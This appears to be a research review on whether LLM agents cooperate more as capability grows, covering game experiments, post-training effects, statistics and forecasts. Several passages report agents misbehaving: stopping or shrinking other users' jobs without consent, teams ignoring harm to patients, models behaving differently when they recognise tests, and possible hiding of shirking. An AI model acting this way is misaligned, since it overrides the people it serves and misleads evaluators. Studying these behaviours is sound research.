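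*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) came close to this by comparing successive versions of the same model. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and usually add a stage that rewards answers that people prefer or that are correct. Liu and colleagues tested one version from each of these three stages in seven open model families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds, with five random seeds for each set of payoffs.

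The table shows how often each version contributed in the public goods game when each contributed unit returned 0.8 units to every player, the highest return tested. The agents could see the last 40 rounds.

| Family | Base | Fine-tuned | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.8% | 40.7% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 98.6% | 35.6% | 3.8% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 98.5% | 50.6% | 45.4% |
| Zephyr-7B | 47.9% | 56.8% | 90.6% |
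| InternLM2-7B | 36.9% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 20.3% | 8.5% | 16.1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 16.8% | 63.9% | 50.7% |
| Average | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |

Post-training changed some models' contributions greatly, but not in a consistent direction. Contributions fell in four model families and rose in three. The average fall was about 18 percentage points, with a standard error of about 20 across the seven families, so it could easily be chance.

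Three of the four falls also started from base versions, those of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu-3, that contributed at least 98 per cent of the time at every return tested. This looks more like always picking the same option than like generosity. Base models have had little training in following instructions, and part of the fall may have occurred because the later versions had begun to respond to the payoffs.

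Results were more consistent in another of Liu and colleagues' games, a commons game in which taking more always gives a higher payoff in the current round and nothing carries over to the next. When overuse was least tempting, agents held back 68 per cent of the time in the base versions, 31 per cent after fine-tuning and 24 per cent after the final stage. Only Nemotron's final version held back more often than its base.

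Post-training also changed how models responded to a longer history of play. *The Memory Curse*, by much the same team, had found that agents can cooperate less when they see more past rounds. In the new experiment, showing 40 past rounds instead of two lowered average cooperation across six games by 1.2 percentage points in the base versions, 8.1 after fine-tuning and 10.9 after the final stage. The drop was larger after post-training than before it in six of the seven families.

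Later training can also raise cooperation again. Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron through seven training stages, some later than those in the table. They found that a later stage, which rewards following instructions, made the model more cooperative in both single-round and repeated games. It still responded more strongly to a longer history than the base model did.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found something similar in a prisoner's dilemma among 625 agents on a grid. Their study included versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had edited to stop them refusing requests. Cooperation followed a different course in the edited versions than in the originals, although their size and pretraining were the same.

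Two models of the same size can therefore cooperate at very different rates because of post-training alone. Capability could still be a cause, because post-training also makes models better at following instructions and solving problems. Liu and colleagues did not measure each version's general capability, so they cannot tell a change in skill from a change in disposition.

### Reasoning training

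Post-training, including training in reasoning, may cause the differences, and this explanation fits the public goods games best. DeepSeekMath's contributions fell from 36 to 4 per cent after a final stage of training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Zephyr's rose from 57 to 91 per cent after a final stage that trained it on preferences between chat answers. All the versions wrote a rationale before choosing, so the gap does not come from letting only some of them reason first. However, the evidence covers only one model family for each type of training.

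Reasoning explains less in other experiments. It made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3.1 in the gossip experiment, and o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort rose. These results don't fit a general tendency of reasoning models to defect.

### Wording, payoffs and language

Different prompts are the most likely reason the same model behaves differently in two studies. GPT-4o almost always contributed in Li and Shirado's public goods game but usually free-rode in *CoopEval*, which told it to maximise its own points.

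Even a change in the prompt's layout can have a large effect. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt described each agent as a strategic player that wants to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

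GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less with the list than with the paragraph, so its cooperation rate must have been at least 76 per cent with the paragraph and at most 24 per cent with the list. The layout also changed cooperation by about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by only 1 point in DeepSeek-V3.2. If DeepSeek-V3.2 cooperated between 24 and 76 per cent of the time with both layouts, GPT-5.2 was the more cooperative of the two with the paragraph and the less cooperative with the list.

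Some details matter much less. When Ye and colleagues changed how the prompt displayed past moves, cooperation mostly shifted by less than 10 points. Experimenters cannot tell in advance which details will matter, so Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need more checks. They ask for the fewest checks when a study explores a possibility, more when it claims to have found a mechanism, and the most when it recommends a policy. The claim that capability makes agents cooperate is about a mechanism, so by this standard it should hold across several wordings, ways of interacting and model families. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not try a wide range of prompts, which might affect each model differently.

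The size of the payoffs can also affect cooperation. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This is like quoting prices in cents instead of dollars, so in theory it should not change the behaviour of a player who cares only about the payoffs. Across 10,000 games with five commercial models in five languages, cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models.

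The scale also reversed the effect of simple instructions. When no number in the game was above 1, all five models cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more when told "You are cooperative". A cooperation rate measured at one scale is therefore a poor guide to how cooperative a model is in general.

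The effect of the scale also depended strongly on the language of the prompt. Wording may partly explain this, because the instruction in the Arabic and Chinese versions was to maximise a reward, although the numbers were penalties. But Curvo and colleagues found little difference when they translated the fishery instructions into Japanese.

### Famous games and identical agents

Vallinder and Hughes warn that a game may be over-represented in one model's training data and under-represented in another's. If so, a difference between models could come from how much each has read about the game rather than from how capable it is. This explanation best fits the single-round public goods game, because the standard answer is to contribute nothing and some models recognize the game from its rules.

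Familiarity explains the commons results less well. The shared pasture is the classic example of an overused commons, from Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. A model that relied on remembering that example should have done at least as well in the pasture as in the mathematically equivalent fishery, but GPT-4-turbo always exhausted the pasture and never exhausted the fishery.

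When every agent in a group runs the same model, a small difference between models can look large. Suppose five agents start with a full lake of 100 tons. If each catches 10 tons a month, the lake lasts indefinitely. If each catches 11, the stock falls to 90, 70 and then 30 tons, and the lake is empty in the fourth month. One extra ton per agent turns a perfect score into a failure because every agent takes it. In a mixed group, agents that catch less might make up for those that catch more.

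A model's result can also reverse in a mixed group. GPT-4-turbo agents sustained the lake in a group of their own copies, but not when GPT-4o-mini replaced one of them. A model's score in a group of its own copies may therefore be a poor measure of how well it cooperates with others.

### What five runs can show

Many of these comparisons use five runs per model. In Rehm's fishery without laws, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in three of five runs at the standard level, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in none. This looks like a clear advantage for the larger model.

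Suppose instead that the two models were equally good and that three of the ten runs happened to succeed. Of the 120 ways to choose three runs from ten, 10 consist only of Sonnet runs, a chance of 1 in 12. All three are just as likely to be Haiku runs, so a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance one time in six, or about 17 per cent of the time. This is the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually look for one below 5 per cent.

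The same experiment found the opposite for the Mistral models, with Mistral Small 4 succeeding in three of five runs and the larger Mistral Large 3 in none. The p-value is 0.17, the same as for the Claude pair, so the two pairs are equally strong evidence for opposite effects of size.

With five runs each, a model that never succeeds differs clearly from another only if the other succeeds at least four times (four successes give a p-value of 0.048). If each model had ten runs and the success rates stayed at zero and 60 per cent, the p-value would be about 0.01.

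Counting agents instead of runs does not solve the problem. In the donor game, each model's five runs had 12 agents per generation, or 60 in all. But agents in the same run respond to one another's gifts and learn from the same survivors, so an early refusal can affect them all. If the behaviour of any two agents in a run has correlation ρ, the 60 agents are worth about

60 / (1 + 11ρ)

independent observations. That is about nine if ρ is 0.5, and only five if ρ is 1. Survival in the fishery is a case of the latter, because the agents share one lake and it either lasts or does not. Ye and colleagues accordingly treated each run as a single observation.

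Agents running on the same model also resemble one another more than people do. On Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' grid, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents running on Llama 4. Adding copies of a model to a group therefore adds less variety than adding people would.

More runs can show that two models differ, but not that capability causes the difference. For that question, each model counts as one observation, and models from the same family are not fully independent. Liu and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed contributions in the public goods game, and found that about 91 per cent of the variation in this effect was between families and 9 per cent was between payoff settings within a family. A study of one or two families could therefore be badly misleading, however many times it repeats each game.

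### The case for a causal effect

Despite these problems, some evidence suggests that capability affects cooperation. A more capable agent should be better at finding what serves its goal. If it cares only about its own score, it should show restraint in the fishery and free-ride in a single-round public goods game. If this is right, a real effect of capability would increase cooperation in some games and reduce it in others, as in the table.

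The tests of separate skills support this in the fishery. Models that could work out the sustainable catch survived longer, and telling weaker models that limit helped many of them survive. The second result compares the same models with and without the limit, so differences in developer or post-training cannot explain it. Some of the failures therefore happened because the models had not worked out the limit. The tests don't establish whether general capability is what lets a model work it out, or whether some of the weaker models understood the limit or merely copied it.

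Comparing the same model with reasoning off and on also holds training fixed. When Rehm turned reasoning on at the harshest level of scarcity, success rates rose by a statistically significant amount, but not in every model. Reasoning is also only one part of capability, so this comparison does not show what would happen if a model became more capable through larger size or longer training.

Comparisons between models from the same developer come closest to testing the effect of general capability. Among the Claude 3 models, for example, only the largest ever sustained a shared resource. But developers may train different sizes of model differently, and may train a small model on a larger one's answers. Rehm's four pairs of models also gave conflicting results.

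The idea that capable agents simply pursue their interests better has exceptions as well. When one agent had the power of a king over a shared pool, GPT-5 did worse than the less capable GPT-4o, even though a patient, selfish king would have let the pool regrow. The idea is also flexible enough to explain many results after the fact. A better test would be to predict each game's result before running it.

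The evidence best supports the claim that skill at working out consequences helps groups in games where restraint also benefits the individual. There is much less evidence that capability makes models more or less willing to give something up for others.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could test the explanations together by training their own models. They would start with versions of several open model families taken from different points in pretraining. Within a family, these versions differ in capability but share a developer and a design. Researchers would then apply the same set of post-training recipes to each version, such as instruction training alone, with human preferences, and with reasoning. Every version needs some instruction training because base models may ignore the payoffs.

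A set of tests unrelated to games would give each version a capability score. The versions would then play several games:

- a fishery, where restraint pays a patient selfish agent
- a single-round public goods game, where contributing does not
- a donor game, where help can return only through reputation
- a crowding game, where copies do badly if they all choose alike

Each game would also have a disguised version with an unfamiliar story, and several prompts that mean the same thing. Some groups would consist of copies and others of mixed or scripted partners. The explanations predict different results:

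| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| General capability | Cooperation changes with the capability score under every recipe |
| Post-training | Recipes differ even between versions with the same score |
| Reasoning training | The reasoning recipe stands apart from the others |
| Prompt wording | The order of the models changes between equivalent prompts |
| Familiarity | The differences shrink when the game is disguised |
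| Identical agents | The differences shrink with mixed or scripted partners |

More than one of these could be true, and the design would show how large each effect is. If capability works mainly by helping agents pursue their self-interest better, its effect should also have opposite signs in the fishery and the public goods game.

The core of the experiment would need 21,600 runs, with 30 for each combination of five families, four pretraining versions, three recipes, four games and three prompts. The disguised games and mixed groups would add more. Liu and colleagues' main repeated-game experiment had 17,640 runs, but it used small models and allowed no discussion between agents. Extending the design to the strongest commercial models would require their developers' help, because outsiders cannot access the intermediate versions.

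## Whether the trends extend to far more capable agents

If capability affects cooperation in games, we can apply that finding to future agents only if the effect also appears in real work and continues in models more capable than those tested so far. In 2026, researchers began to check whether results from games carry over to work.

### From games to scientific reports

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) compares 41 open-weight models' play in six games with the quality of the scientific reports that teams of the same models write. The models have 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

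Four teams of two or three agents work one after another to produce a report on a synthetic dataset, for example one that identifies faulty sensor readings. The teams share one budget, so a team that uses too much may leave the writers unable to finish. GPT-5.4-mini scores each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

The table shows how much each score changed when a model's average move in a game was one standard deviation higher. The analysis controls for model size, reasoning and three benchmark scores. Only the figure marked with an asterisk could easily be zero.

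| Average move in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the lowest effort limits everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Contribution towards averting a shared loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Contribution to the group in a public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Amount taken from a shared pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043* |
| Amount taken when members can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
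| Amount withdrawn to improve a team's product | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition can be measured, is distinct from general ability, and predicts how well teams work. But in the table, models that contributed more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports, so it doesn't show that more cooperative models make better teammates.

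The last row is the most consistent, and Kumar and colleagues interpret it as showing that using up shared resources harms a team. But in that game, withdrawing units lowers an agent's own payoff and improves its group's product, so a free-rider would withdraw nothing. If all ten agents withdraw the same whole number of units, they succeed only if each withdraws at least 6 of a possible 10. Withdrawing more than that is wasteful rather than selfish.

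The two largest coefficients, +0.651 and −0.520, are for nearly the same game, played with and without punishment. When two predictors overlap this much, a regression can give them large opposite effects that mean little separately. The estimates are also less precise than they look, because the game results vary only between the 41 models, but the published equation treats 3,473 combinations of model and condition as separate observations.

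The games provide unusually broad evidence about the effect of model size. On a scale from 0 (the best outcome for the group) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium), a tenfold increase in size moved a model about 0.06 closer to the group's best outcome, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.016 to 0.099. The typical difference between model families was larger, at 0.084. Reasoning models were not clearly closer to the group's best outcome, or further from it, than other models.

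### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied tasks that look more like ordinary work, in which several users make requests that compete for a shared resource. Either one agent, the coordinator, serves all the users, or each user has a separate agent and the agents can message one another.

The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. In one, researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5's teams achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value and its coordinator 64 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, scored 12 and 32 per cent. Opus had the larger gap in percentage points (34 against 20), but its teams achieved a larger share of their coordinator's value (47 per cent against 38). In another setting, developers share a queue for adding code to a release.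 There, Opus had the smaller gap, at 11 percentage points against 15.

Paliskara and colleagues tested five models in a fully booked clinic that has to fit in urgent patients. The table shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. In these cases, the facts about each urgent patient arrived over several calls.

| Model | Coordinator | Team | Gap in points | Gap when all facts came in one call |
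|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 35.7 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 25.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 14.8 | 3.5 |

The best coordinator, GPT-5.6-sol, had the widest gap when the facts were scattered. Doing the work well alone did not guarantee that a model would do it well in a team.

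Many of these failures had little to do with greed. In the computing task, 82 per cent of GPT-5.6-sol's agents took any action in teams of four, but only 25 per cent did in teams of 16. When friends ordered a meal or booked a trip together, one agent often checked out before another's message reached it. Paliskara and colleagues blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they were rerun without it.

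In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so scoring by total output can reward agents for overriding one another.

### Problems that nobody owns

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that failures among agents with the same goal will tend to ease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but warns that conflicts between agents with different goals may get worse. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that greater capability can amplify exploitation, but their experiments vary how the agents interact and do not isolate the effect of capability.

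Recent studies of teams with a shared goal do not show the predicted easing of cooperation problems. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams served business goals better than single agents but followed ethical guidelines less closely. When some agents in a simulated consultancy refused to help with a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and continued the work.

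Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether more capable models narrow this gap. In one task, agents write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but they cannot do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program must treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety target. Even if it treats nobody else, the average cost is $1,445 per patient.

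A team of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases than a single agent running on the same model. The difference was about 1 percentage point for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1, 35 for Opus 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 59 for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. The Mythos Preview team missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 cases than the single agent did. In a second task, where agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others.

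The gap did not consistently shrink as models became more capable. It is also an imperfect measure of teamwork, because a model that already does badly as a single agent has less room to do worse in a team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. Accounting for these behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage across the five models from 24 points to 4. Such an analysis cannot prove the cause, and the pattern was weaker in the news task.

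The interventions are better evidence. It reliably helped to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The agents had mostly kept to their assigned tasks, as their training encourages, so a model that follows instructions more closely could be more likely to ignore a problem outside its own task.

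### What a forecaster would have said in 2024

We can test extrapolation on the past. Imagine someone at the end of 2024 who knew only the results of the fishery experiments and the donor game. From GPT-4 to GPT-4-turbo to GPT-4o, the survival rate had risen from 6.7 to 40 to 53.3 per cent, and a straight line through these figures reaches 100 per cent two releases later. The forecaster might have made four predictions:

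| Prediction from the 2024 results | What researchers found in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Newer models will sustain a fishery more often | Mostly right. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time, and six of Rehm's eight models succeeded in at least three of five runs at the standard level |
| Only very large models will manage it | Wrong. A model with 14 billion parameters did |
| More capable models will also cooperate more in other games | Wrong in single-round games, where reasoning models contributed less and most newer models defected |
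| Claude models will cooperate most and OpenAI's least | Unreliable. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four models in Zúñiga Bolívar's prisoner's dilemma |

The forecaster would have predicted the fishery results correctly but should not have generalised from them. A pessimist could have drawn too bleak a general conclusion from the same results. In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cited them as a warning because even the best model exhausted the resource in nearly half its runs.

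Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, provide a more direct test of whether generosity has grown. They assume that an agent tries to maximise

own payoff + λ × (total payoff of all players)

and estimate λ from its choices in single-round games. A selfish agent has a λ of 0. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gains the defector 2 points and costs the pair 1 point in total, so an agent resists the temptation if λ is at least 2.

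The estimate for GPT-4o was 4.1, with an interval of 3.3 to 10. It was 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and 0.00 for GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-4o's choices were also the least consistent, which makes its value hard to estimate precisely. Even so, its successors were less generous, so GPT-4o's generosity would have been a poor basis for predicting theirs.

Concluding that newer models have become selfish would be equally rash. In another test, the same five models played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player also chose how much effort to make. With no instruction about whose payoff mattered, they reached the best joint outcome in 9 per cent of games, and in 89 per cent when they could first agree on a contract they knew nobody would enforce. A purely selfish player would ignore such a contract, and agents told to be selfish reached the best outcome in only 10 per cent of games.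 Although the prompts may have encouraged cooperation by suggesting what to put in the contract, the result shows that an agent with an estimated λ of zero may still keep a promise.

### Reasons to expect improvement to continue

The best reason for optimism is that agents have become better at foreseeing a collapse. The extreme catches that emptied lakes in 2024 had almost disappeared in Rehm's 2026 experiments. Predicting the consequences of an action is useful in almost any task, so developers are likely to keep improving this ability even if they never think about cooperation.

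More capable agents may also be better at making agreements. In *CoopEval*, GPT-5.2 earned far more with contracts than GPT-4o did. Agents still have room to improve. When Huang and colleagues let agents write enforceable contracts for a fishery, the agents often set the catch limit much too low. Once a contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12 per cent of rounds.

Software agents might be able to make commitments that people cannot. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the inability to commit to a peaceful agreement as a major cause of costly conflict, and suggests that AI systems could overcome it by being transparent to one another. Huang and colleagues propose that agents could inspect each other's code before working together, to check for concern for others. Most of this work is still theoretical.

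Agents that are copies of one another might cooperate even in a single round. Each could reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are the only likely outcomes. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports that current models cooperate more when told that they are similar to their partner, but that it makes little difference whether the similarity score they are given is meaningful or random. A more capable agent might notice that a score was meaningless and stop cooperating.

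Contracts also have a limit that skill alone does not remove. Suppose two companies' agents build software together. A contract can require each to contribute, but if nobody can observe effort, it cannot require them to work hard. Huang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, selfish agents fall short of the best joint outcome under every contract available to them. One condition is that the best outcome is sometimes not an equilibrium under any such contract, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Huang and colleagues accept that the result fails if contracts can cover everything that matters.

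Their experiment shows the problem. With enforceable contracts, agents told to be selfish chose the cooperative action in 82 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas, but reached the best joint outcome in only about 40 per cent because they put in less effort. More capable agents might be better at both detecting and hiding such shirking.

### Why greater rationality does not settle the outcome

The folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, shows why even highly rational agents are not guaranteed to cooperate in a repeated game.

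In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points a round and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose two players, Ann and Bob, value each round at 0.9 times the one before, and if either departs from the expected pattern, both defect in every later round.

If both agents expect cooperation, continuing to cooperate is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 points to each. Defecting now earns 3 points and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, so both cooperate.

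If both players expect defection, defecting in every round is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points to each. A player who cooperates once gets nothing in that round, which leaves 0.9 × 10 = 9. Both therefore defect, although each knows they could have had 20 points if both had cooperated.

Unequal patterns can last too. Suppose Ann defects in every third round and Bob always cooperates, so that Ann averages 2.33 points a round and Bob 1.33. Bob is most tempted to defect in the round before Ann does. Even then, continuing the pattern is worth about 13.4 points to him and defecting is worth 12, so he keeps cooperating.

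| Expected pattern | Value of continuing | Value of departing |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 20 | 12 |
| Both always defect | 10 | 9 |
| Ann defects every third round (Bob's values) | 13.4 | 12 |

In general, sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that are possible in the game and give each player more than it could guarantee itself. Here, a player can guarantee itself at least 1 point a round by always defecting. Greater rationality would stop Ann and Bob from miscalculating, but it would not determine which of the three patterns they follow, because all three are rational. The pattern depends on what each player expects the other to do.

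The mechanisms in *CoopEval* have the same limitation. As Tewolde points out, the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not show whether a language model will recognise or choose it.

Agents can fail to cooperate even when they share a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a simulation in which two models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained on American driving rules and had learned to move right, while the other had been trained on Indian rules and had learned to move left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each rule was sensible, but the two conflicted, so learning either one more thoroughly would not have helped.

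What to expect from far more capable agents depends partly on how they are trained. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) argues that developers mostly train AI to treat the world as a fixed source of feedback. Deploying such a system changes how others behave, so its training no longer matches the world it acts in. On this view, an AI could be extremely good at solving tasks without having learned to settle on a shared pattern of behavior with others. This argument applies to current training methods and would be weaker if developers trained future agents among other agents that also adapt.

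### Reasons for doubt

Once models score near the maximum, the scores can't show whether a more capable model would cooperate better. DeepSeek-V3's agents, for example, caught 119 of a possible 120 tons in the fishery. Researchers can make the game harder, but the result then depends on how hard they make it. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in every run at Rehm's standard level and in none at the harshest.

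The games also fix what agents can do. In the fishery, a stronger model can still only request a catch. In the real world, greater capability gives an agent new ways to use up a shared resource. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later.

Future training may also differ from past training. A company that trains agents to win negotiations could reverse a trend that came from training chatbots to be helpful.

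A further problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model cooperates 90 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 50 per cent otherwise. An older version that recognises 20 per cent of tests would score 58 per cent, and a newer version that recognises 80 per cent would score 82 per cent, even though its behaviour outside tests has not changed. Recognising a test could also lower the score, since a model that recognises a public goods game may give the textbook answer and contribute nothing.

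Either way, the error may grow with capability, because a more capable model is likely to recognise more tests. The growing error would then look just like a trend in cooperation. Disguising the games would help, as would using realistic tasks such as the clinic, if the models do not recognise those as tests too.

Competition between agents could also change their incentives. In *CoopEval*, selection favoured cooperation once the agents had repetition, mediation or contracts, but the simulation rewarded models for their own points. If users instead choose whichever agent beats its rival, only the difference in points matters. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who defects alone finishes 3 points ahead, while mutual cooperation and mutual defection both end in a tie. Even patient players then have no reason to cooperate. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, selecting agents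 on relative performance could favour traits such as aggression and spite. Tewolde's questions for ongoing work include whether cooperation survives among stronger agents without exposing weaker ones to exploitation.

The studies also did not test the best current models. As of December 2026, the strongest public ones are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Paliskara and colleagues tested models up to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, Srinivasan and colleagues tested models up to Mythos Preview, and the original fishery and donor-game results come from models that are more than two years old. A forecast about far more capable agents therefore has to extrapolate first to today's best models and then to future ones.

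### Extending a trend and extending a mechanism

A forecaster can extend a trend by assuming that the next model will continue the line. Kumar and colleagues estimate a gain of about 0.06 for each tenfold increase in model size. At that rate, a model halfway between the selfish equilibrium and the group's best outcome would have to grow more than a hundred million times larger to reach the best outcome. The data give no reason to expect the trend to stay linear over that range.

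One way to predict how far more capable agents will behave is to work out why current agents behave as they do and whether the same causes will still apply. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* recommends experiments in which different motives predict different behaviour, as they do in the last round of a game with a known end. Such experiments let researchers test for motives without relying on a model's own explanation of its behaviour.

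The fishery offers the best case for expecting a mechanism to hold in more capable agents, because telling weak models the sustainable limit prevented many collapses. If foresight improves, agents should seldom destroy a resource by mistake when preserving it is in their interest. Someone who understood in 2024 that better reasoning helps agents pursue their own interest could have predicted both the success in the fishery and the free-riding in single-round games. But this mechanism doesn't explain every result, since GPT-5 still emptied the shared pool in Borah's experiment when it had the power of a king.

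Crowding should persist too, because identical agents with the same information and no communication can divide up a task only by chance. Greater capability does not change this, although more capable agents may be better at choosing at random or at using small differences between their prompts. Unobserved effort will also remain a problem for selfish agents, however capable, until someone finds a way to observe it.

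Diffusion of responsibility is a weaker case. Naming a safety lead helped, which suggests the problem will recur wherever a designer divides a task and makes nobody responsible for the whole. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the size of the effect varied greatly between the two software tasks.

Researchers have not established why GPT-4o gave up more for others in single-round games than its successors do, or why newer models keep agreements that nobody enforces. Until they do, there is no good basis for predicting whether far more capable agents will be more or less generous.
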